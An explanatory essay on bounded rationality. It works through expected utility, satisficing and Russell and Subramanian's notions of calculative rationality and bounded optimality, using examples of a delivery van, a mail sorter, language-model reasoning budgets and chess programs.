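# Bounded rationality and agents that act as if they were calculatively rational

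## Four ways an agent that must compute can be rational

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, memory and information make choices, and how well they could choose. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, a firm, a game-playing program or a machine that sorts letters. Economists and philosophers have long defined an agent's best choice as the one with the highest expected utility. This standard leaves out the work of finding that choice. The omission is harmless when a computer can find the best option in a second or two, but on other problems the work would take longer than the agent will exist. Much of the subject concerns which problems allow a real agent to match the standard, how closely it can do so, and what it means to call the agent rational when it falls short.

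### Expected utility and Bayes' rule

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. If an option $P$ leads to outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its expected utility is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

The usual argument for maximising this quantity is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists three conditions that the theorem places on preferences between gambles. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never form a cycle. Second, if it ranks $P$ above $Q$ and $Q$ above $R$, then it is indifferent between $Q$ and some mixture of $P$ and $R$. Third, mixing $P$ and $Q$ with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses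 its preference between them. For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as the agent does. The theorem does not address how the agent arrives at its preferences or how long that takes.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and they have to change when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the change. If $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ a piece of evidence, then

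$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\, P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) and $P(H \mid E)$ its probability afterwards (the posterior).

A driver can cross town by a bridge or by the ring road. The ring road always takes 35 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 60 when it is jammed, and the driver thinks a jam is 20 per cent likely. The expected time over the bridge is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so a driver who cares only about time takes the bridge. Then the radio reports a jam. The station reports 90 per cent of real jams, and on 10 per cent of clear days it reports one by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a jam rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. The expected time over the bridge rises to nearly 48 minutes, so the driver should take the ring road. Even if the bridge turns out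 to have been clear, the ring road was the rational choice, because expected utility depends on what the agent has reason to believe.

An ideal Bayesian holds a probability for every hypothesis, updates them all at once by Bayes' rule, and immediately draws every logical consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this last ability logical omniscience. The driver's problem, with one bridge and one report, can be solved by hand. But a city with thirty bridges, each clear or jammed, has $2^{30}$ possible states, more than a billion. If jams on one bridge tend to cause jams on others, the ideal Bayesian may need a separate probability for every state.

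### Simon and Good on the cost of choosing

Economic theory credited its "economic man" with clear knowledge of his situation, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to work out which action served them best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon made the classic objection that there was no evidence that people perform such computations, or could, when facing choices of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to assume it.

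Simon proposed treating limits on computing capacity as part of the problem the agent faces, like the top speed at which an animal can run. He wrote that some of what theorists call the environment may lie inside the organism's own skin. An agent with such limits might sensibly use a simpler procedure than maximising. In Simon's example, a person selling a house settles on 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can take the first offer that reaches that price, without comparing all possible offers. Simon called this kind of threshold an "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology, and later called the procedure satisficing.

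The statistician I. J. Good approached the same difficulty from within probability theory. He observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. In 1971 he named the corrected standard "type II rationality" and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men kept expected utility as the standard for rational choice in their early writings. They objected that it left out the time and effort needed to reach the choice.

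Good's definition leaves open whether to count the cost of deliberation for a single decision or over the whole working life of the procedure that makes the decisions. The two counts lead to different theories.

### Four notions of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish four properties that a designer might want an agent to have: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality.

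Their formal definitions start from behaviour. At each instant the agent receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver, and performs an action. An agent function $f$ assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. One possible action is to do nothing, which is what an agent does while it is still working out its answer, so the function records delays as well as decisions. The designer has a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments in which the agent may find itself, a probability $p(E)$ for each, and a utility function $U$ over the histories that can unfold there. The value of an agent function is its expected utility across the set:

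$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

Here $\mathit{effects}(f, E)$ is the history that results when an agent behaves according to $f$ in environment $E$. The utility function is part of the designer's statement of the problem, and the agent need not represent it.

*Perfect rationality* means acting at every moment so as to maximise expected utility given the information received so far, with no delay for computation. The perfectly rational agent function is the best one there is:

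$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

The search for the maximum runs over all agent functions, including those that no machine could carry out. To mark the difference, Russell and Subramanian take a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that it can run, and the agent function $\mathit{Agent}(l, M)$ that results when $M$ runs program $l$. The functions open to the machine are then

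$$\mathit{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \mathit{Agent}(l, M) \}$$

Feasibility is a much stronger condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, but it is feasible on $M$ only if some program running on $M$ produces the right output at the right time. In any environment of interest, $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is usually not in $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$, because the next percept arrives before the machine has finished processing the last one.

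*Calculative rationality* means eventually returning the choice that would have been rational when deliberation began. Many programs in artificial intelligence have this property, which is easy to overrate. A calculatively rational agent may answer too late to be useful, or it may answer from old information. A route planner that starts at 8:00 and finishes at 8:07 returns the best route as of 8:00, even if a lorry overturned on that route at 8:03. Russell and Subramanian call the resulting behaviour "absurdly far from being rational" in practice. They also mention a proposal by Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman to keep environments simple enough for calculative and perfect rationality to coincide, which other researchers strongly opposed. The proposal does seem too restrictive as a rule for what to study, but it correctly describes where the problem disappears, and such simple environments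 do exist.

*Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best combination of computations and action for a single decision, taking into account the time the computations use. This is how Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality, though they grant that he may have meant something broader. Suppose a planner can deliver a rough route now or a better one after seven minutes of work. The extra work is worthwhile if the better route saves twelve minutes, but not if it saves four. A metalevel-rational agent always chooses correctly. But it would need to know how long the better route is to be sure of the saving in advance, and that is most of what the seven minutes of work would reveal. Deciding what to compute also takes computation, and is often harder than the original problem. Still, rough rules for when to stop computing have proved useful.

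*Bounded optimality* means running the program that performs best, among all programs a given machine can run, in a given set of environments:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the value of the agent function that $l$ produces on $M$. The search now runs over programs, which are what designers actually control, and so the standard is one that some program is bound to meet. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, puts the reason plainly: a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest. Finitely many can still be a great many. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits to fill and can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. That a best one exists is a long way from knowing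 which it is.

Russell argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for an agent with limited computing power, because one can't sensibly ask what to do when working out what to do is impossible. He thinks one can ask only which configuration would do best on average. That goes a little further than it needs to. The best action given the agent's information is often well defined, and an outside observer with more time may be able to name it, but the agent can't always be blamed for missing it. A bounded-optimal program will sometimes choose badly because the changes that would have fixed that case would have done more harm in other cases. On a feeble enough machine, the best available program may perform poorly nearly all the time.

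### A van with ten stops, and with twenty

Consider a van that leaves a depot, makes a number of deliveries and returns. The distance between any two points is known and is the same in both directions, and the shortest round trip is the best. With 10 stops there are 10! orders in which to visit them. Each route has the same length driven backwards, so a program need check only half:

$$10!/2 = 1{,}814{,}400$$

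A computer that checks a million routes a second finishes in about 1.8 seconds. If loading the van takes fifteen minutes, the delay makes no difference, and the program does as well as a perfectly rational agent would.

With 20 stops there are 20!/2 routes, or roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and the same program on the same computer needs about 38,500 years. It is still calculatively rational because it would eventually return the shortest route, although far too late for anyone to use it.

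The problem itself is not that hard. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a better method in 1962. Suppose two partial routes have visited the same ten stops and have both ended at the same one of them. The ten stops that remain are the same for both, so the longer of the two can never be part of the best trip and the program can forget it. With the last of those ten stops fixed, the other nine can come in 9! = 362,880 different orders, and of all these only one survives. In symbols, let $C(S, j)$ be the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits every stop in the set $S$ and ends at stop $j$, and let $d(i, j)$ be the distance between two stops. Then

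$$C(S, j) = \min_{i \in S,\ i \neq j} \left[ C(S \setminus \{j\}, i) + d(i, j) \right]$$

The program starts with sets of one stop, where the answer is the distance from the depot, and builds up to the full set. It then adds the trip home and takes the smallest total. A generous estimate of the work for $n$ stops is $n^2 2^n$ steps. For 20 stops that is about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps, which take seven minutes at a million steps a second. The resulting route is as short as the one that would have taken 38,500 years to find.

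An agent can handle a problem if its program and machine can find the ideal choice, or one nearly as good, before the choice is due. Whether they can depends heavily on the program. With fifteen minutes to plan, the van's agent can check every route for up to 12 stops. A computer a hundred times faster would raise that limit to 14, while the Held-Karp method would raise it to 20 on the original computer.

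Memory is also a limit. The full table for 20 stops has about ten million entries, or some 42 megabytes at four bytes each, so it would not fit into an eight-megabyte machine however long the driver could wait. The limit has since moved but not disappeared. The Held-Karp method needs eleven days for 30 stops and more than fifty years for 40.

### Three readings of "as if"

With 10 stops, the van's computer chooses as if it held beliefs about every possible world and consulted a general theory of utility, though it does neither. In economics, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory may treat people as if they maximised utility without claiming that they carry out the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who speaks this way concedes that the agent is not really a maximiser but claims that it behaves as if it were. Simon wanted to know about the agent's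 procedure, meaning how it searches and when it stops.

Friedman's phrase does not specify how close the resemblance must be. This section distinguishes three readings, using working labels that are not established terms.

In an *exact match*, the agent makes the same choices as the ideal agent, and makes them in time. Both of the van's programs achieve this with 10 stops. With 20 stops, only the Held-Karp program does, and only if the roads don't change after it starts. If a road closes five minutes before departure, the program no longer matches the ideal agent, because it needs seven more minutes to account for the closure. If two routes are equally short, either counts as the ideal choice.

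*Near match* is the reading on which the agent's expected utility falls short of the ideal agent's by at most a stated amount $\varepsilon$:

$$V(f_{\mathrm{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) - V(f, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon$$

If the van has 200 stops, neither program can realistically finish, but we can still put a limit on how much longer a given route is than the shortest one. A computer can find the shortest network of roads that connects the depot and all the stops in well under a second. The shortest round trip, with any one leg removed, is also a network that connects them, so the round trip can't be shorter than the shortest network. If that network measures 230 kilometres and the van's route 250, the route is at most 20 kilometres too long.

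A van can also drive around the network, covering each link twice and skipping stops it has already visited. As long as the direct way between two stops is never longer than a detour, this trip is at most twice as long as the best one. This guarantee is weak, since if the best trip takes four hours, the van's can take eight. A claim of near match means very little without a number for the gap. Even a small gap doesn't mean the choices are similar, because two routes of almost equal length may share hardly any legs.

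Satisficing is similar to this reading but differs from it because Simon's seller has a fixed price in mind. An offer that meets that price is guaranteed to be close to the best obtainable offer only if the best is not much higher than the price.

An agent makes *no predictable error* if a given observer cannot say in advance where it will depart from the ideal. For example, a dispatcher may be quite sure that a 200-stop plan isn't the shortest possible but be unable to point to a leg that should change. For that dispatcher, the planner has no predictable error. The plan could still be much longer than the shortest one, because the dispatcher's inability to find the mistake doesn't limit its size.

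It also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose the planner always sends the van to the nearest unvisited stop, and all the stops lie along a straight road, two of them 1 and 5 kilometres east of the depot and two of them 2 and 10 kilometres west. The van visits the near eastern stop, the near western one, the far eastern one and the far western one, then returns to the depot. It drives 36 kilometres, when the shortest round is 30. Someone who sees only the finished plans for large, scattered rounds may never notice the habit, but someone who knows the rule can predict the zigzag before the van leaves the depot.

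## A mail sorter with the best program its machine can run

The Held-Karp method finds the van's route much faster than checking every route, but it may not be the best program the van's computer could run. To prove that a program is bounded-optimal, we have to show that no other program on the same machine does better, and nobody knows how to do that for most machines. Russell and Subramanian wanted a case simple enough to allow a proof, so they chose a machine that sorts letters.

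### How the sorter works

A feeder delivers a letter, a scanner records the address, and the machine reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if it hasn't sorted the letter before the next one arrives. What happens to one letter has no effect on the next, so the program with the highest expected score on a single letter is also the best over a whole day.

The machine has a stock of recognition procedures, which might be neural networks of different sizes. Procedure $r_i$ has a run time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, which is the expected utility of acting on its answer immediately. A program is a fixed list of procedures. The machine runs them one after another on the same image, then acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

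The best list depends on how time matters. Russell and Subramanian's running example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds.

Under a *fixed deadline*, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. That procedure is $r_2$ if the deadline is 6 seconds for every letter and $r_3$ if it is 8. Running $r_1$ first would waste two seconds on an answer the machine would never use.

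Under a *fixed cost of time*, each second of run time subtracts $c$ from a procedure's value, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest $q_i - c\,t_i$. When $c = 0.04$, the three procedures have values of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.42. Since $q_i = 0.1\,t_i$ for all three, $r_3$ is best whenever $c$ is below 0.1, and none of them is worth running when $c$ is higher.

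Under an *uncertain deadline*, the designer knows only a probability distribution for when the next letter will arrive. Russell and Subramanian assume that the machine gets a warning just in time to act, so it never jams. They leave aside the harder case with no warning, as when a researcher keeps improving a paper while a rival may publish first. Even with the warning, a list of several procedures can beat any single one, because a quick procedure provides an answer if the deadline comes early.

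### Finding the best list

It never pays to run a worse procedure after a better one, so the designer need only consider lists in increasing order of quality. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th procedure on the list finishes, and let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$. Each procedure improves on the answer before it, but only if it finishes before the deadline. With $q_0 = 0$, the value of a list $s$ of $m$ procedures is

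$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (q_i - q_{i-1})\,[1 - P_d(T_i)]$$

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. There are seven lists to compare.

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 7 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| $r_1, r_2$ | 2, 7 | 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25 |
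| $r_1, r_3$ | 2, 9 | 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.21 |
| $r_2, r_3$ | 5, 12 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The highest value is 0.25. In the last two lists $r_3$ never finishes in time, so the tie is between $r_2$ alone and $r_1$ followed by $r_2$. Starting with $r_1$ gives the machine a poor answer when the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, where $r_2$ alone would give none. It also delays the better answer from 5 seconds to 7, and the loss from that delay equals the gain from having the early answer.

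A perfectly rational sorter would act on the same image without delay, so it would score at least 0.7, the value of $r_3$'s answer given instantly. The best program scores at least 0.45 less than the perfectly rational sorter, so the two are not a close match. The best program still beats the 0.21 scored by a sorter that always waits for $r_3$, the most accurate procedure.

With three procedures a designer can write out every list. With 40 there are $2^{40}$ lists in increasing order of quality, more than a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid most of the work with a dynamic programme, a method that builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, as Held and Karp's does. Let $S(i,t)$ be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure $r_i$ at time $t$. Then

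$$S(i,t) = \max_{k < i}\left[ S(k,\, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\,(1 - P_d(t)) \right]$$

where $k = 0$ stands for having run nothing yet. In the example, $S(1,2)$ is 0.16. The best list that ends with $r_2$ at 7 seconds extends this one and adds 0.3 × 0.3, which gives 0.25. A better procedure at the end of a list can never do harm, because the machine keeps its earlier answer until the new one is ready. The designer can therefore read the best value from the entries for $r_n$, the highest-quality procedure.

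For $n$ procedures with a total run time of $L$, the number of steps grows as $n^2 L$. Forty procedures with run times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds have a total run time of 820 seconds, so the method takes about 1.3 million steps. It is slower when run times need finer units, because $L$ is then larger, but for some common deadline distributions Russell and Subramanian give methods that don't depend on $L$.

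### What the simulation found

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated sorter with 40 networks of this kind. They assumed that a network which runs for $t$ seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. This probability is 59 per cent after one second, 83 per cent after two and nearly 99 per cent after five, so the later seconds add very little accuracy. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which takes no time and is never worse than a mistake.

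The overall score combined accuracy, the rejection rate and speed. Both the best list and the best single network scored highest at about 6 letters a minute, where the list scored about 7 per cent higher on the same hardware. The list gained mainly by rejecting fewer letters, since a short network had usually produced some answer before the warning came.

Two rules of thumb did less well. The first, choosing the network that would finish in time for 90 per cent of letters, did badly when letters arrived an average of three seconds apart or less, but caught up with the best single network when they arrived more slowly. The second, choosing the network whose run time equalled the average gap between letters, worked when that gap was two seconds or less but fell far behind when it was above five. In a further test, the average gap stayed at 20 seconds while its spread varied. The best list's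 score hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew with the spread.

The 7 per cent figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and the weights in the score, so it is not a forecast for a real sorting office. The advantage when mail arrives irregularly seems more general, because it comes from having an answer ready early, whatever the exact curve.

### A program for any deadline

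A small change in the hardware or the flow of letters can change which list is best. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting or searching methods, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors. They call a method optimal if, on large inputs, no other method is faster by more than some fixed multiple.

Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. Program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

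$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

In words, a machine $k$ times faster would make up for all the program's faults, at least in sufficiently complex environments. The same $k$ has to work against every rival. How demanding the standard is depends on the size of $k$ and on the problem. If the van's computer ran at a quarter of its speed, the Held-Karp method could plan 19 stops instead of 20 in fifteen minutes. But for the mail sorter, a factor of four matters a great deal.

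The looser standard allows a single program to work for every deadline. Russell and Subramanian call it a universal program, and it uses a scheduling method that Russell published with Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991. The designer works out the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the machine runs these programs in that order. In the three-procedure example, no procedure finishes within 1 second. The best choice is $r_1$ for 2 seconds, $r_1$ for 4, and $r_3$ for 8.

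On a machine four times faster, the first run of $r_1$ finishes after 0.5 seconds, the second after 1 second and $r_3$ after 2.75 seconds. Russell and Subramanian compare programs by their *performance profiles*, which give the quality of the answer the machine would return if the deadline came at any given moment.

| Moment of the deadline (seconds) | Universal program, fast machine | $r_1, r_2$, original machine |
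|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2.75 to 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The universal program is at least as good as the other program at every moment, so it does at least as well whatever the distribution of deadlines. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 10 seconds, the universal program scores about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.25 for the other.

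Most of that advantage comes from the faster hardware. On the original machine, the universal program finishes $r_3$ only after 11 seconds and scores 0.16. On the fast machine, a designer who knew the distribution could run $r_3$ alone and score about 0.58. The universal program performs somewhat worse than the best program on either machine, but its designer doesn't have to know when the deadline will fall.

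The factor of four comes from doubling the run lengths. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end after 15 seconds, and the next run, of 16 seconds, ends after 31. If the deadline falls just before 31 seconds, the longest finished run lasted 8 seconds, roughly a quarter of the time available. No other schedule has a better worst case. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve the factor of four. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) covers the intermediate case, where the designer has some advice about the deadline, such as a probability distribution.

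The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. For the mail sorter, a warning is enough. But when each second of delay makes the result less valuable, someone must specify how good a result has to be before the program stops and acts. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, Simon's term for the house seller's acceptable price, which the seller also has to get from somewhere.

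### The designer's own search

The proofs apply only when the designer starts with a set of procedures and already knows their qualities, run times and the distribution of deadlines. "Best" means best among lists of those procedures. A program that first checked whether an address was typed or handwritten, and then picked a suitable network, might well do better, but the machine in the model can't run it. Russell later defended starting with very restricted machines and environments as the way to make progress. That approach is reasonable so long as the results carry over to less restricted ones.

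A more serious objection is that $V$ counts the time the machine spends on each letter but not the time the designer spends finding the program. This omission is harmless when there are only 40 networks to compare. But Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Bounded optimality moves the work of finding the program from the agent to the designer, and a designer who tried to compare every possible chess program would face a computation as hopeless as any the ideal agent faces.

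One reply is that the design work is done only once. A sorter that handles 6 letters a minute around the clock sorts more than three million a year, so a week of design work for a 7 per cent gain is probably worthwhile. But this reply works only if the search for the best program ends. If we also count the designer's time, we have to ask how best to search for programs, and answering that takes time too. I think the definition survives the objection, because a standard can be correct even if nobody can find a program that meets it. The objection is still a reason against treating bounded optimality as a practical target for complicated agents, and Russell and Subramanian expect the strict version to be hard to achieve for such agents.

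The problem remains if the agent chooses its own computations as it goes along. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing which deliberation to carry out is computationally hard in three basic settings. Svegliato and Zilberstein observe in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents* that existing methods for deciding when to stop a computation rely on extensive advance work, which again falls to the designer.

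Russell and Subramanian offer a partial answer in a theorem about learning. Suppose a learning program studies practice letters and produces one procedure for each possible run time. Each procedure's quality is within $\epsilon$ of the best procedure of its kind with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the estimate of its quality is off by at most $\epsilon_q$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_q$. The designer then builds the list with the highest estimated quality. If the truly best list contains $m$ procedures, the probability that the learned list falls short of it by more than $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ is below $m(\delta + \delta_q)$. The term $\epsilon$ allows for learned procedures that are worse than the best of their kind. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list and underrate a better one.

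With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, both failure probabilities at 0.001 and five procedures in the best list, the learned program falls short of the best program the machine can run by at most 0.04, with a probability above 99 per cent. That best program may itself be far from ideal. Under a standard statistical bound, estimating a network's quality to within 0.01 takes about 38,000 letters, or a little over four days' post at 6 letters a minute. The theorem also assumes that the run times and deadlines are known, and it applies only to kinds of procedure for which such learning is possible. The learning happens outside the agent, and the score does not account for the resources it uses.

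### Later attempts with real programs

Research on algorithm configuration goes further towards counting the cost of the search. A designer has a program with many adjustable settings and wants the ones that work best on a given kind of problem. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, give the user a utility $u(t)$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as the run time $t$ grows. The designer tries each candidate on sample problems and cuts off any run that reaches a limit $\kappa$. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is still running at the limit, and let $\bar{U}$ be its expected utility when cut-off runs count as having finished at $\kappa$. This flatters the candidate, because those runs would really have taken longer, but only by a limited amount. If $U$ is the true expected utility, then

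$$0 \le \bar{U} - U \le p\,u(\kappa)$$

If an answer after an hour is worth only 0.05, and 10 per cent of runs are still going by then, cutting them off introduces an error of at most 0.005, so the designer doesn't need to know how long those runs would have taken. The procedure returns a candidate within $\epsilon$ of the best one with a chosen probability, and the paper bounds how long this takes. In the worst case the number of runs has to grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many runs.

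Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, tested an improved method for choosing settings on four real solvers for logical formulas, with 20 sets of problems. Each of the 80 searches took four days. Compared with what SMAC, a widely used method without guarantees, found in the same time, the new method's result was within 10 per cent in 71 searches, clearly better in four and clearly worse in five. The new method also calculates how far its choice may fall short of the best settings it has tried, and how likely a new random choice of settings is to beat them all. For every solver, the possible shortfall was still large after four days on at least one set of problems.

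This is progress on the objection, because the designer's search now has a stated time and error. But the guarantee covers only the settings of an existing solver, not solvers that nobody has written. It also depends on the utility function. In the 2023 SAT Competition, an annual contest for such solvers, each program had up to 5,000 seconds per problem. With the same scoring formula and a limit well below 1,000 seconds, the fourth-place program would have beaten the winner.

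The uncertain deadline comes up again in work on language models, which can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) measures what amounts to a performance profile. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model answer from what it has written so far. They repeat this with larger and larger limits and record the average quality of the answers at each.

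*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar idea in training. The method draws the token limit at random from a chosen distribution, so the model is rewarded for good answers at short limits as well as long ones. This is the mail sorter's objective with tokens in place of seconds, but there is no proof that the trained model is the best program its hardware could run. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that the distribution stays fixed while the model's abilities change. Varying the distribution may well speed up training, but if it describes when users will interrupt, changing it also changes the problem being solved.

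## Game-playing programs, exact in small positions and fallible in large ones

A chess program can play perfectly once only five pieces are left on the board, but no program can guarantee perfect play while all thirty-two remain, and nobody knows what perfect play would look like there. The utility is easy to state in both cases because only the result matters: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

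### Minimax and solved games

The usual ideal for such games is minimax, a rule that gives every position the result that would follow if neither player made another mistake. A finished game has its actual result. In any other position $s$, let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. Then

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v(s_a) & \text{if the program moves next} \\ \min_a v(s_a) & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

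Suppose the program can either attack or trade queens. The opponent has three replies to the attack. The program wins and scores 1 after two of them, but the third refutes the attack and the program scores 0. After the trade, every reply leads to a draw, which scores ½. Minimax values the attack at 0 and the trade at ½, so the program trades. Against an opponent who replied at random, the attack would score ⅔ on average, and an ideal Bayesian would attack if it thought the refutation less than 50 per cent likely. Minimax gives the best guarantee against all opponents, but an agent that knows its opponent's weaknesses can sometimes do better.

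When few pieces remain, a computer can apply the rule to every position by working backwards, a method called retrograde analysis. It lists all the positions and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. The finished list is an endgame tablebase. According to *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), play from a tablebase forces mate from all 175,168 positions with king and rook against king, in at most 16 moves.

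The same paper shows how much worse a rule of thumb can be. Its hand-designed strategy for this endgame mated from 62 per cent of the positions against one optimal defender, but from only 9 per cent against every possible defence. In the 53 per cent that make up the difference, the strategy beat the optimal defender but failed against some other defence that was no better in theory.

A program that looks up its move in a table does no reasoning about chess during the game. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, calls such a choice implicitly rational, meaning that it is the best one by the agent's preferences, although the agent never calculated this. Someone else's computer did the calculation earlier. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced the first free tables for seven pieces on the chess site Lichess. Each further piece multiplies the number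 of positions by several dozen, so such tables will not cover the opening.

Researchers have completely solved some simpler games. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program can get at least a draw against anyone from the starting position. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists Nine Men's Morris and awari, a game of sowing seeds into pits, as solved. The researchers who solved awari used the solution to check two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that the programs had played a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time.

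### Searching as far as time allows

Minimax could in principle also solve full chess, but Russell and Subramanian remark that a calculatively rational chess program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose the right move. If the program had three minutes for a move, it would finish in about 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> years. On a computer a billion times faster, it would still take 10<sup>41</sup> times too long.

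Practical programs therefore look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Older programs made these estimates with handwritten formulas that counted the pieces and scored their placement. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking eight single moves ahead means evaluating 30<sup>8</sup> positions, or about 656 billion. At a million positions a second, this takes more than a week.

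Much of that work is unnecessary. In the earlier example, a program that has already valued the trade at ½ can reject the attack as soon as it finds the refutation, without examining the other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, returns the same answer as the full search to that depth. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 1.6 million positions, which takes less than two seconds.

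The program still has to choose a depth, and it can't predict exactly how long a search will take. Iterative deepening avoids the problem by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the last search that finished. It is a simple anytime method, meaning one that has an answer ready whenever time runs out and tends to improve it if given longer. The repetition adds little work. If each extra move of depth multiplies the work by 30, all the shorter searches together add less than 4 per cent. With ideal pruning the multiplier is between 5 and 6, and the shorter searches add about a fifth.

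Learning has since replaced most of the hand-written formulas. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its neural network estimates the game's result and assigns each move a probability, which serves as a first guess about which moves are worth examining.

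AlphaZero doesn't search every move to the same depth. It builds up a tree of positions in repeated simulations, each of which normally adds one position. At every branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average estimate of the positions already searched after that move, $P$ is the network's first guess and $N$ is the number of earlier visits. Promising moves get more visits, while $U$ ensures that the search occasionally tries the others. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

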